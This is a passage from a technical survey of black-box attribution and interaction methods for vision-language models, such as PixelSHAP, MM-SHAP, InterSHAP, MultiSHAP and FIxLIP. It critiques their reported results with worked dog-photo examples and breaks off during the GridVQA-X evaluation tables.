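For captions and other long answers, most methods measure the *similarity* between the new reply and the original. One common measure is the cosine similarity of their word counts, which can be higher for a reversed answer than for a reworded one. Suppose the original reply was "No, both are not white" and masking the brown dog changes it to "Yes, both are white". The replies have five and four words and share three, so their similarity is 3/√(5 × 4), or about 0.67. "No, one of them is brown" gives the same answer as the original but shares only the word "no", so its similarity is 1/√(5 × 6), or about 0.18.

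*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) uses a version of this measure that gives common words less weight. This version still doesn't account for "yes" and "no" being opposites. Embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a vector, are better for matching paraphrases, but two sentences on the same subject can have similar embeddings even if they contradict each other.

It can also be unclear whether the answer has changed. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, describe a model that located a horse "on the sidewalk", then at a "city intersection" after the input was edited. The second answer was more accurate, but even a person couldn't tell whether the two answers meant the same thing. No single similarity threshold works for every question. The toolkit *ICX360* (2025) leaves the choice to the user, offering four value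 functions for one of its methods.

For the dogs, asking for a one-word answer and counting the replies would be better. Similarity is more useful when there is no short answer to extract.

### Masking whole objects with PixelSHAP

Goldshmidt (2025), in *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On*, applied this approach to closed models, including GPT-4o. GroundingDINO first finds the objects in the photo, and SAM (Segment Anything Model) traces their outlines. PixelSHAP then masks objects alone and in combination, sends each altered photo to the model with the same question, and compares each reply with the original reply by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. It uses these similarities to estimate a Shapley value for each object.

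The shape of the mask affects the results. If it follows a dog's outline exactly, the silhouette may still show that a dog is there. A rectangle removes the silhouette but may also cover part of a neighbouring object. Goldshmidt prefers a rectangle that leaves the neighbouring objects visible.

To test the method, Goldshmidt gave GPT-4o everyday photos with boxes around the objects. GPT-4o wrote a question about each photo and chose the object someone would have to look at to answer it. The results below use the preferred mask. The last two rows show simple rules that need no queries.

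| Model or rule | Chosen object ranked first | Chosen object in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.5% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 52.7% | 86.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.8% | 83.3% |
| Most central object | 37.5% | 75.9% |
| Largest object | 22.7% | 61.1% |

Goldshmidt's reported improvement of 23 to 30 percentage points over choosing the most central object applies only to the two closed models. For the open-weight models, the improvement was 12 and 15 points.

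The scores clearly contain information about the objects, but the test measures whether PixelSHAP finds the object that GPT-4o labeled as relevant, which may differ from the one the tested model used. Goldshmidt concludes that the closed models focus more precisely on relevant objects. The difference could also arise because LLaVA's wording varied more between replies, which would make the similarity scores noisier.

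A second measure depends more directly on the models' responses. Masking the object that PixelSHAP ranked first lowered the similarity of the replies by 27.6 points for GPT-4o and 21.4 for LLaVA. Masking the largest object lowered it by 23.7 points, a figure Goldshmidt doesn't break down by model. PixelSHAP's advantage over simply picking the largest object was therefore small at best.

PixelSHAP saves queries by starting with versions of the image that mask only one object. Goldshmidt writes that these alone achieve a 92% correlation with exact Shapley values, citing Horovicz and Goldshmidt's TokenSHAP, an earlier method for text. But Horovicz and Goldshmidt don't state this figure in their text. They graph the cosine similarity between approximate and exact scores for words in text prompts. *Attention, Please!*, the PixelSHAP paper, doesn't make this comparison for images.

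A high cosine similarity is also easier to reach than a high correlation. Suppose the exact scores of three objects are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the approximate scores are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The ranking is reversed and the correlation is −0.93, but the cosine similarity is 0.76.

When only one part is masked at a time, Horovicz and Goldshmidt's formula ranks the parts in the same order as occlusion, so it has the same problem with redundant parts. Adding random combinations helps, but even with every combination the results are not exact Shapley values, because the formula subtracts the average similarity without a part from the average with it. In the dog example, using all combinations equally would give −0.125, 0.375 and 0.075, which differ slightly from the Shapley values of −0.1, 0.4 and 0.1.

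### Measuring the shares of image and text with MM-SHAP

PixelSHAP never masks the question, so it can't compare the roles of image and text. Parcalabescu and Frank designed MM-SHAP for this purpose. It masks words and image patches together, estimates a Shapley value φ_j for each and ignores the signs:

text share = Σ_text |φ_j| / (Σ_text |φ_j| + Σ_image |φ_j|)

In the dog example, the text share is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4), or about 17%. The white dog's −0.1 counts towards the image share because it affected the output, even though it lowered the probability of "No".

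Parcalabescu and Frank give two objections to the simpler method of measuring how much a model's accuracy falls without the image. If a model misreads the image and answers wrongly, removing the image can't make the answer any less accurate, so the image seems unused. And if a model correctly judges that a photo of a dog doesn't match a caption about a cat, it will probably also report a mismatch for a blank image, so its accuracy won't fall. MM-SHAP avoids both problems because it measures changes in the model's output, whether or not the answer is correct.

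MM-SHAP masks a word by replacing it with a special token used in the models' training, and masks a patch by setting its pixels to zero. It sizes the patches so that there are about as many patches as words, usually 16. For p parts, it uses 2p + 1 random combinations.

Matching the numbers of image and text parts matters because the shares depend on how finely the input is divided. If the two dogs were a single image part, the Shapley values would be 0.25 for the image and 0.15 for "both". The text share would rise from 17% to 37.5%, with the same model and probabilities. Treating each modality as a single part would avoid this problem and need only four outputs, but the scores couldn't show which words or patches mattered.

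Parcalabescu and Frank tested CLIP, LXMERT and four versions of ALBEF. LXMERT, from 2019, joins image and text through cross-attention. The table shows the models' average text shares when they judged whether a caption matched a photo and when they answered questions.

| Model | Matching captions | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.3% | Not tested |
| LXMERT | 35.5% | 51.5% |
| ALBEF, trained further to answer questions | 64.1% | 66.7% |
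| ALBEF, trained further to locate objects | 56.6% | Not tested |

Earlier studies disagreed about whether such models rely more on text or on images. These results suggest that the balance depends on the model and the task. Further training also affects it, as the two versions of ALBEF show.

The text share was also fairly stable when accuracy changed. LXMERT scored the correct caption above a false one 69.2% of the time in a test of counting small numbers. In a harder version designed to detect a bias towards small numbers, this fell to 42.6%, but the text share only fell from 47.3% to 46.4%. Parcalabescu and Frank take such results as evidence that MM-SHAP measures something separate from accuracy, although a measure that responded weakly to everything would also be stable.

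Sampling errors could contribute to this, because a random error makes the absolute value of a score larger on average, for words and patches alike. With equal numbers of words and patches, this moves the text share towards 50%, even when the share is averaged over many examples. CLIP's 50.3% is therefore weaker evidence of an even balance than LXMERT's 35.5% is of reliance on the image.

### Extending MM-SHAP to models that write

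Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) extended MM-SHAP to models that generate text. For each output token, they calculate the Shapley values of the parts of the input and scale them so that their absolute values add up to one. They then average these values over the whole answer, which gives every output token equal weight, so "the" counts as much as "brown", as it does in attention maps for whole answers.

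The four models tested were open-weight and had about 7 billion parameters each. Their text shares were between 85% and 97% when they answered questions about photos, and 1 to 30 percentage points lower when they explained their answers.

The high text shares don't prove that the models made little use of the photos. The text specifies the task, so masking it can make any sensible answer unlikely, even one that depends heavily on the photo. Text would then have a large share for "Are both dogs white?" even if the model's answer depended on the color of both dogs in the photo.

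Researchers have applied the same idea to sound and video:

- *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (2025) reports that Qwen-Audio relied significantly more on text than on sound, although it performed better than the other model tested.
- *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) found that models generally underused video compared with the question and the possible answers. Adding more wrong answers to choose from increased the contribution of the video.
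- *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026) covers six models that recognise speech from sound and lip movements. Three of them convert sound and video into equal numbers of features, which makes the shares easier to compare.

MM-SHAP needs probabilities, so it can't run unchanged on most leading closed models. One could replace each probability with the share of repeated replies that give the answer being explained, but an input with 36 image patches and 36 text tokens would require 145 masked versions. With 20 replies for each version, explaining one answer would take 2,900 queries.

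### Using fewer queries

Shen points out that masking takes more computation as the resolution of the image and the length of the answer increase. Newer methods reduce this computation by using fewer parts, fitting the scores more efficiently, or training a second model to predict them.

In *Evaluating Visual Language Models on Visual Grounding for Visually Impaired People*, Azim, Borg and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of parts by applying Kernel SHAP to image regions. Their method, VG-SHAP, compares the model's replies by the similarity of their embeddings, so it needs only text from the model. SAM divided one photo of a bottle into 89 regions, which have 2⁸⁹ combinations, and VG-SHAP used 300 of them. It chooses the combinations with the largest Kernel SHAP weights. Those that show only one region or mask only one have the largest weights, and they make up 178 of the 300.

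Azim and colleagues then switched to Grounded SAM2, which divides a photo into larger parts, each a whole object. On 50 photos, this cut the time per image from 288 to 17 seconds and raised the average overlap with the regions people had marked as evidence from 0.35 to 0.45 out of 1. On the full validation set, the overlap was 0.45 for Gemma 3 4B and 0.43 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

Azim and colleagues warn that the low overlap may come from how the photos were divided rather than from the models. They also tested only open-weight models, although VG-SHAP would work with closed ones.

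Qin, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, instead adapt LIME to several modalities. They fit one linear model to image regions and words together, with a penalty that pushes unimportant parts, or a whole modality, towards a score of zero. On questions about photos, they compared LEMON with MM-SHAP and with DIME, another extension of LIME:

| Model explained | Method | Model calls | Time | Deletion score (higher is better) |
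|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | LEMON | 2,714 | 7.5 s | 1.10 |
| CLIP | MM-SHAP | 96,030 | 9.8 s | 0.76 |
| CLIP | DIME | 180,857 | 61.3 s | 1.28 |
| LXMERT | LEMON | 5,126 | 20.6 s | 1.37 |
| LXMERT | MM-SHAP | 103,622 | 30.7 s | 0.99 |
| LXMERT | DIME | 263,610 | 42.6 s | 1.41 |

The headline saving of 35 to 67 times applies to CLIP, while the saving for LXMERT was about 20 to 51 times. MM-SHAP's call count is surprisingly high, because 2p + 1 combinations would be only 81 for 40 parts. The size of the saving may therefore depend on how Qin and colleagues ran MM-SHAP or counted its calls. LEMON's scores varied between runs, with average rank correlations of 0.68 for CLIP and 0.60 for LXMERT.

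LEMON needs a number from the model, and Qin and colleagues did not test it on a closed model. One could send each input several times and use the share of replies that give the same answer as that number, but LEMON already requires thousands of calls, and this would multiply them.

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, explain a language model's replies without querying it at the time of explanation. They collect replies in advance and train a second model to judge how well sentences in a prompt and a reply fit together. They use the second model to train a third, which scores how much each prompt sentence influences the reply. The method covers only text, and its explanations can be wrong if the trained models don't imitate the original well.

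Masking a few whole objects is currently the best-supported way to reduce the number of queries needed to explain a closed vision-language model. Goldshmidt showed that it can be used with GPT-4o and Gemini, and Azim and colleagues measured the benefit of using larger parts. There is much weaker evidence that the resulting scores are faithful to the model, because both tests mainly compare the scores with objects or regions that people or GPT-4o labeled as relevant.

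### What these scores add to an attention map

Unlike attention weights, black-box scores measure how changes to the input affect the model's output, and they can be negative. Parcalabescu and Frank compared Shapley values with Chefer, Gur and Wolf's attention-based maps for CLIP. The maps hardly changed when a caption became false, and the correct and incorrect words got similar scores. Shapley values could show whether a word raised or lowered the match score. In one false caption, the word "keyboard" lowered ALBEF's score but raised CLIP's and LXMERT's, which suggests that only ALBEF treated the word as a mismatch.

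The scores depend on how the model behaves when parts are missing, and masking a photo can itself cause unusual behaviour. Each score also describes only one part. In the dog example, "both" has a Shapley value of 0.1. But adding the word raises the probability of "No" by 0.3 when both dogs are visible and by 0.1 when only the white dog is visible, lowers it by 0.1 when only the brown dog is visible, and doesn't change it when neither is. This average doesn't show that the word matters most when the model can compare the two dogs. Showing that requires scores for pairs or larger groups of parts.

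## How do black-box methods measure interactions between image and text?

Black-box methods score pairs or larger groups of input parts by changing several parts together and comparing the model's outputs. Some treat the whole image and the whole text as two parts and estimate how much the model depends on combining them. Others score every pair of a word and an image patch.

### Removing the interactions from a model

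One way to find out whether a model benefits from interactions is to remove them and measure its accuracy again. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, do this with EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive projection). EMAP replaces the model's scores with those of the closest additive model, in which the image and the text each add a fixed amount whatever the other one is. For N pairs of a text t_i and an image v_i, the additive score is

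f̂(t_i, v_i) = (1/N) Σ_j f(t_i, v_j) + (1/N) Σ_j f(t_j, v_i) − (1/N²) Σ_j Σ_k f(t_j, v_k)

The first term is the text's average score over all the images, and the second is the image's average score over all the texts. Both include the overall average, so the last term subtracts it once. EMAP needs the model's score for every text with every image, including pairs that don't belong together.

Suppose a dataset combines two photos with two questions. The table shows the model's raw scores for "Yes", and the model answers "Yes" when the score is positive.

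| Question | Two white dogs | White dog and brown dog | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are both dogs white?" | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| "Is either dog brown?" | −2 | 4 | 1 |
| **Average** | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

The model answers all four combinations correctly. For "Are both dogs white?" and the photo with the brown dog, the additive score is 1 + 1.5 − 1 = 1.5, so the answer changes from "No" to "Yes". The other additive scores are also positive, so the additive model answers "Yes" every time and is wrong in two of the four cases.

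Hessel and Lee applied EMAP to LXMERT on VQA 2.0 and GQA, two datasets of questions about photos. The datasets' creators had balanced the questions so that models would need both image and text. With EMAP, accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA 2.0 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 23.4% and 18.1%, so the separate effects of image and text were useful too.

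The results were different for seven tasks that nobody had balanced in this way, such as recognising the intent of an Instagram post. In six of them, removing the interactions barely lowered performance. On one set of tweets, for example, a model that could combine image and text judged the sentiment correctly in 80.9% of cases, and still did so in 80.7% without its interactions. A linear model that could not combine them scored 76.1%, so interactions explain little of the gap between the two models. The exception was a task about how a tweet's image relates to its text, where removing the interactions lowered the F1 score from 53.4 to 51.0.

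The models in these results may still have computed interactions, because EMAP reveals an interaction only if removing it changes enough answers to affect accuracy. For example, the earlier toy model that needs both parts outputs 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. Its additive scores are 0.75 with both parts, 0.25 with either one and −0.25 with neither. If a score above 0.5 means "Yes", replacing the outputs with the additive scores changes none of the answers, even though the interaction is 1.

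Hessel and Lee point out that an additive model can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of one image feature and one text feature. The exceptions are "exactly one is present" and its opposite. But with three features in each modality, additive models couldn't perfectly fit any of more than 5 million randomly sampled functions. A small loss under EMAP is therefore more informative about a particular model and dataset than about whether a task could benefit from combining image and text.

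The number of queries also grows with the square of the number of examples, so 500 examples need 250,000 scores. Hessel and Lee recommend using random samples of about 500 examples when the full test set is too large, but scoring even one such sample would be expensive with a closed model.

### The share of a model's output that comes from interaction

Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, designed InterSHAP to measure interactions whether or not they improve accuracy. It masks whole modalities, so a model of image and text needs only four outputs per example. Let A be the effect of adding the image alone, B the effect of adding the text alone and I their interaction. For one example, the score is

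InterSHAP = |I| / (|A| + |B| + |I|)

In the earlier example with the dog photo and the question, the photo alone added nothing, the question alone added 0.4 and the interaction was 0.4, so InterSHAP is 50%. It would also be 50% if the interaction were −0.4, because the formula ignores the sign. A high score can therefore come from synergy or redundancy.

For a whole dataset, InterSHAP averages each effect over the examples before it takes absolute values. If the interaction is 0.4 in half of the examples and −0.4 in the other half, the score is zero, even though every answer depended on an interaction. Wenderoth and colleagues offer a local version, which calculates a share for each example and then averages the shares. It avoids this cancellation, but they found it less exact on artificial data with known interactions.

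On real medical data, the interaction shares for whole datasets were small, between 0.4% and 1.9% for models that identified cell types from RNA and proteins, and between 1.2% and 12.3% for models that predicted diagnoses or deaths from hospital records. Removing interactions with EMAP did not reduce accuracy for the cell types. However, Wenderoth and colleagues report that predictions for two rare cell types depended largely on interactions. These types made up only about 6.5% of the training data, so they had little effect on the dataset-wide shares or the EMAP result.

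*Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports small shares even after training that encourages synergy. The share rose from 5.78% to 7.32% on UR-FUNNY, a humour dataset, and from 1.34% to 2.54% on hospital data.

Such percentages aren't always comparable, even when they have the same name. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) gives an example where the output is 1.05 with both modalities, 0.4 with only one, 0.6 with only the other, and 0 with neither. It calculates the interaction's share as 2.4%. Wenderoth and colleagues' formula gives an interaction of 0.05 and a share of 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%.

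The choice of replacement for the missing modality also matters. In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) replace it not with a blank but with an edited image or text that changes the model's prediction. Their method, counterfactual modality attribution (CMA), combines the original and edited versions to get the usual four outputs. They tested it on Qwen3.8 Omni Flash through a commercial API, using 47 dermatology cases, each with a photo, a description and five possible answers.

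They calculated the log-odds of the model's choice from the probabilities the API returned for the first token of the answer. The interaction accounted for 28% to 38% of the total, depending on the length of the description. As the descriptions became longer, the text's own share rose from 30% to 53%, and the image's fell from 42% to 16%.

This experiment shows that outsiders can measure an interaction through a commercial service if it returns probabilities. But the shares describe the difference between the original case and edits chosen to change the answer, so they can't show that Qwen combines image and text more than the medical models that Wenderoth and colleagues tested. Besides running the queries, Hasić and colleagues used a separate system to generate the edits, which took 45 to 71 seconds per input on one graphics processor.

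### Separate maps for the interaction

A modality's share doesn't show which part of the photo interacted with the question. To locate the interaction, *DIME* (Lyu, Liang and colleagues, 2022) splits a model's score for one example into EMAP's additive part and the remaining interaction, then applies LIME to each. This gives two maps of the image and two of the text.

One photo shows a bottle and a wine glass on a glass table. Asked what the table is made of, LXMERT answers "glass". The additive map of the image highlights all the glass objects, because each makes the answer more likely whatever the question is. The interaction map highlights only the table. An ordinary LIME map combines both effects and highlights the table and the bottle.

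To test the separation, Lyu and colleagues kept the photo and changed the question. On VQA 2.0, the image's interaction map changed greatly, with an average cosine distance of 0.808, while the additive map hardly changed (0.001). The additive map is almost guaranteed to be stable because the calculation averages the image's effect over many questions. Its stability confirms that the calculation works as intended but provides little evidence about whether either map is faithful.

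They also asked five people with some knowledge of machine learning to judge whether LXMERT had relied on the image, the text, their interaction or a mixture. Over 52 examples, average confidence rose from 2.23 out of 5 with LIME to 3.77 with DIME, and agreement rose from 0.18 to 0.57 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. But everyone saw the LIME maps first, and people can agree on a wrong explanation.

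DIME is difficult to use when a model returns only an answer. Lyu and colleagues tried it on such a model by giving the chosen answer a score of 1 and the others −1. The maps were often meaningless because masking parts of the input didn't change the answer. Most leading closed models pose the same problem, unless repeated replies vary enough to give a more gradual score.

The interaction maps also don't show which word interacted with which image region. The map for the glass table shows that the table mattered in combination with the question, but not whether the important word was "table" or "made".

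### The Shapley interaction index

Scoring a pair requires a decision about the rest of the input. In the earlier table of eight combinations, the interaction between "both" and the brown dog was −0.1 with the white dog hidden and 0.2 with it visible. The *Shapley interaction index* averages such values over all the combinations S of the other parts:

I_ij = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] Δ_ij(S)

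Here Δ_ij(S) is the usual four-output interaction between parts i and j, with the parts in S visible throughout. The fraction gives every size of S the same total weight. With three parts, the third is either hidden or visible, and each case has weight ½. The index is therefore 0.05 for "both" and the brown dog, and 0.25 for "both" and the white dog.

Suppose two image patches, A and B, show the same dog. A model outputs 1 if it receives the word "dog" and at least one of the patches, and 0 otherwise.

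| Pair | Interaction with the third part hidden | Interaction with the third part visible | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" and patch A | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| "dog" and patch B | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Patch A and patch B | 0 | −1 | −½ |

The two patches share the synergy with the word, because each adds something only while the other is hidden. The index for the pair of patches is −½, because they are redundant when the word is present. A table that pairs words only with patches would leave out this value, so a reader couldn't tell that either patch alone would have been enough.

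The *Banzhaf interaction index* averages the same values as the Shapley index but gives equal weight to every combination instead of every size. The two indices are equal for three parts but can differ greatly for more. If the dog covers 20 patches and any one of them is enough, a patch interacts with the word only when the other 19 are hidden. The Shapley index for each patch and the word is 1/20. The Banzhaf index is 1/2¹⁹, or about 0.000002, because hiding all 19 is one of 524,288 equally weighted combinations. A map with Banzhaf weights could therefore leave a large, easily recognised dog almost blank.

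### MultiSHAP

*MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) scores every pair of an image patch and a text token. It divides a photo of 224 by 224 pixels into 49 patches, so the five tokens of "Are both dogs white?" give a matrix of 49 by 5. The method repeatedly gives the model a random subset of patches and tokens. For each pair of a patch and a token missing from the subset, it records the model's output with neither added, with only the patch, with only the token, and with both, and calculates the interaction from these four outputs. Each entry in the matrix is the pair's average interaction across the subsets.

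A heat map can show a row or column of the matrix, with red for positive interactions and blue for negative ones. Wang and Wang summarise the matrix with a *synergy ratio*. If S is the sum of the positive entries and P is the sum of the absolute values of the negative entries, the ratio is S/(S + P). A ratio above 0.5 means positive interactions outweigh negative ones.

They tested three models on 500 examples from each of four datasets. ViLT answered questions about everyday photos, GestaltMML diagnosed rare genetic conditions from photos of faces, and CLIP matched photos with captions.

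| Dataset | Model | Average synergy ratio | Examples with a ratio above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2, everyday questions | ViLT | 0.515 | 52.9% |
| GestaltMatcher, rare conditions | GestaltMML | 0.517 | 53.1% |
| MSCOCO captions | CLIP | 0.558 | 50.8% |
| Flickr30K captions | CLIP | 0.537 | 56.3% |

Wang and Wang interpret the differences as signs of how the models reason about each dataset. However, all the averages are close to 0.5, and sampling errors would push the ratio toward 0.5. A random error is as likely to be positive as negative, so it adds about equally to S and P. Each entry averages only about 32 values, because there are 128 random subsets and each has a one-in-four chance of omitting both members of a given pair.

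The ratio was higher for conditions with more distinctive facial features, ranging from 0.543 for Angelman syndrome to 0.613 for Cornelia de Lange syndrome. This fits Wang and Wang's interpretation, but the comparison covers only three conditions.

The captions offer a more direct comparison because the photo stays the same while the text changes. For a photo of a baby with a banana, the ratio was 0.571 with the correct caption and 0.474 with a false caption about a watermelon. The word "watermelon" had negative interactions with the banana. A photo of onions gave a similar result. These are selected examples, but the scores respond sensibly to a mismatch.

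### Two white dogs and the answer "No"

In one of Wang and Wang's examples, ViLT correctly answered "No" to the question "Are both dogs white?" The brown dog had strong positive interactions with the question, and the white dog had negative ones. Positive interactions added up to 32.74 and negative ones to 46.64 in absolute value, so the positive share of the total was about 0.41.

They conclude that the negative interactions helped the model by filtering out misleading evidence from the white dog, but the matrix doesn't show that the model suppressed the white dog's influence. If the output is the score for "No", a negative interaction means that the white dog and the question together lower that score. In that case, a simpler explanation is that the white dog was evidence against the correct answer and the brown dog outweighed it.

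It is also not entirely clear which answer the scores explain. Wang and Wang describe the output as the logit, or raw score, of the predicted answer, but the definition below their formula says that it belongs to the correct answer. The two answers are the same in the dogs example but differ when the model is wrong. In another example, ViLT predicted "orange" as the colour of a white bottle top, and colourful objects elsewhere in the fridge had positive interactions with the question. These objects contributed to the mistake if the score was for "orange", but made the correct answer more likely if it was for "white".

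### Does MultiSHAP work with closed models?

Wang and Wang write that their method applies to closed models because it needs only outputs. This is correct in principle, but they used the answer's logit for questions and the similarity between embeddings for captions, and a closed chat service may return neither. They tested only ViLT, GestaltMML and CLIP, all on a laptop.

One could replace the logit with the share of repeated replies that say "No", but this would take a very large number of requests. For the five-token question about the dogs, 128 subsets require about 24,000 outputs, or about 11,000 if the program reuses those that occur more than once. With 20 replies for each, explaining one answer would take more than 220,000 requests. Kim and colleagues likewise note that scoring pairs quickly takes too much computation when there are many patches and tokens, so researchers often have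 to group parts or restrict the pairs they examine.

The name MultiSHAP is also a problem, because the method's pseudocode draws every subset with the same probability, which gives the Banzhaf index, not the Shapley index. The question about the dogs has 54 parts, so each pair has 52 others. Under uniform sampling, about 96% of the subsets include between 19 and 33 of these others. The Shapley index gives those sizes only 28% of the weight and gives much more weight to nearly empty and nearly complete inputs than uniform sampling does.

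The paper's text mentions stratified sampling, which means drawing subsets of different sizes in fixed proportions. This could correct the weights, but the pseudocode doesn't include it. Drawing all sizes equally often wouldn't be enough, because small subsets leave more pairs missing and would contribute to more of the scores. The program would also have to reweight the results. Unless the actual code does both, the published matrices contain Banzhaf scores. These may still be useful, but they would understate redundant evidence such as the dog that covers 20 patches.

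### FIxLIP

Baniecki and colleagues chose Banzhaf weights deliberately for FIxLIP, a method for CLIP and similar models. FIxLIP approximates the model's output v(M) for every set of visible parts M with a constant, a score for each part and a score for each pair:

v̂(M) = e_0 + Σ_i e_i + Σ_ij e_ij

The sums include only parts and pairs that are visible in M. The method looks for the scores that minimise

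Σ_M p^|M| (1 − p)^(n − |M|) [v(M) − v̂(M)]²

The setting p, which Shapley weights don't have, is the probability that a part stays visible. At p = 0.5, all the masks count equally. At p = 0.7, the method gives more weight to masks that leave about 70% of the input visible, because these inputs look more like the photos and captions the model was trained on.

This advantage comes with a drawback when evidence is redundant. In the example with two patches of the same dog, the score for "dog" and patch A equals the probability that patch B is hidden, which falls from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.3 at p = 0.7. More natural inputs contain more redundant evidence, so fewer of them show the effect of one patch without the other.

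The other reason for using these weights is speed. Each part is visible or hidden independently of the others, so FIxLIP can draw masks for the image and the caption separately. Because CLIP also encodes the two separately, a thousand masked images and a thousand masked captions need only 2,000 encoder passes, and comparing every image with every caption gives a million similarities. In tests, this made running the model more than 20 times faster and the whole explanation about five times faster.

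The million similarities contain less information than a million independent samples would, because each masked image and each masked caption is used in a thousand of them. Baniecki and colleagues prove that an estimate from a thousand masked images and a thousand masked captions is at least as precise as one from 500 independent pairs, and possibly much more precise.

The shortcut needs only the embeddings that CLIP's encoders produce, not the model's weights, so it could also work with a service that returns embeddings. It doesn't work for LLaVA or a typical chat service, where changing the question means running the language model again.

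In the test with four pictures and a caption that named some of them, FIxLIP with Banzhaf weights (p = 0.7) scored between 0.81 and 0.85, however many objects the caption named. With Shapley weights it scored between 0.82 and 0.86, so Banzhaf weights didn't make the explanations more accurate here. Moeller and colleagues' gradient method did better when the caption named two or more objects, but it needs access to the model's weights.

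FIxLIP did better than that method at finding sets of tokens for which CLIP computed especially high or low similarity. It also identified tokens whose removal raised the similarity. The setting p = 0.7 worked best when the test hid up to half of the input, and p = 0.3 worked best when it hid more. This is largely expected, because each setting fits the scores to masks like those in its part of the test.

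In one of their examples, a photo with parking meters, the strongest interaction was between the caption token "doll" and a patch containing the printed word "dollar". CLIP seems to have matched the word's spelling instead of its meaning. A pair score can expose this mistake, but an ordinary heat map would miss it because highlighting the patch doesn't show which word it was matched with.

The number of pairs limits the method to fairly small inputs. A version of CLIP with 196 image patches and 30 text tokens has 25,425 pairs, including those within the image and within the text. Baniecki and colleagues therefore suggest scoring single tokens first, then examining only pairs among the top 72, which leaves 2,556. This could exclude a token whose positive and negative effects cancel out, even if it takes part in strong interactions.

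### What pairs can answer and what they miss

A signed matrix of patches and words can show interactions that a heat map can't. For example, it can show whether the brown dog interacts more strongly with "white" or with "both", and whether each interaction raises or lowers the score for the answer "No". Comparing the matrices for two captions can show which interactions changed with the wording. If the matrix also includes pairs of patches within the image, it can show that two patches are redundant.

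A negative interaction score can still mean either redundancy or conflict, as *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) also notes for models that control robots. The model's outputs for each input alone help to distinguish the two. If the brown dog and a caption each raise the score for "No", but together raise it little more than either does alone, they are redundant. If one raises the score alone and the other cancels that effect, they conflict.

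Averaging can also hide an interaction among three parts. The Shapley interaction index for "both" and the brown dog is only 0.05 because it averages −0.1 without the white dog and 0.2 with it. The difference, 0.3, is the interaction among all three parts. It is larger than any of the three pair scores and corresponds to the comparison in the question.

In more extreme cases, every pair score is zero. Suppose a model outputs 1 when an odd number of three parts is visible and 0 otherwise. Each pair has an interaction of −2 when the third part is hidden and 2 when it is visible, so both indices are zero for all three pairs. The matrix would look like an additive model's. *Learning What Pairs Miss for Higher-Order Multimodal Alignment* (2026) uses similar artificial data, in which two codes together determine a third but neither alone gives any information about it.

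Scoring triples would catch these cases but would take much more computation. With 49 patches and five tokens, there are 245 pairs of a patch and a token, but 5,880 triples of two patches and a token. Using fewer, larger parts reduces the computation. If each of the two dogs and each of the question's four words is one part, there are only 64 combinations, enough to calculate every interaction exactly. At 20 replies per combination, that would take 1,280 requests to a closed model, although the result couldn't show which part of a dog mattered.

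## How far can black-box explanations be trusted?

Nobody knows beforehand how an ordinary model combines a photo with a question, so there is nothing to check an interaction score against. Even Ky and colleagues' benchmark had to judge maps by the models' responses to masking. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to answer in a way they already know, then checking whether the explanations reveal it. Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) did this in *GridVQA-X* with two models of the same design. One had to learn the objects' relative positions, while the other could use a shortcut instead.

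### A model that uses position and one that doesn't

The pictures are grids of coloured shapes. In a typical question, "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?", the red squares to the left of the circle are the targets and the blue circle is the anchor. Some questions have two or three anchors. Others ask whether a target exists, how many shapes there are regardless of position, or how two counts compare.

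Belsare and colleagues generated an easier and a harder set of pictures for counting questions, such as how many red squares are left of the blue circle. In the easier set, every red square is in the right place, so a model can ignore "left of the blue circle", count all the red squares and always be right. The harder set also has red squares in the wrong places, so a model that counts them all gets too high a number. When a question has several anchors like the blue circle, the generator tries to add red squares that meet all the conditions but one, so that skipping an anchor also leads to a wrong answer.

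They trained one copy of MDETR, a transformer from 2021, on each set. Each copy first learned to draw boxes around the objects in the question and then to answer it. The position model answered almost every question about the harder pictures correctly. The shortcut model scored 100% on the easier pictures and 49% on the harder ones, but this 49% averages very different results:

| Question about the harder pictures | Shortcut model's average accuracy |
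|---|---|
| Shapes, wherever they are | 100% |
| Comparing numbers of shapes | 94% |
| Whether a shape is in a certain position | 53% |
| How many shapes are in a certain position | 11% |

Guessing would give about 50% in the third row, so the shortcut model had learned next to nothing about position.

### What the explanations showed

Belsare and colleagues then applied three methods that draw maps (DIME, MultiSHAP and MultiViz) and two that give a single number for the whole interaction (EMAP and InterSHAP). *MultiViz* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) is not a black-box method because it requires the model's weights to compute the gradient of the output with respect to one word, then the gradient of that result with respect to every pixel.

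The score for a map is the share of its total weight that falls on the targets and anchors, ignoring signs. A map that highlights nothing else scores 1. These are the averages for the sparser grids:

| Method | Position model | Shortcut model |
|---|---|---|
| DIME | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| MultiViz | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| MultiSHAP | 0.616 | 0.689 |

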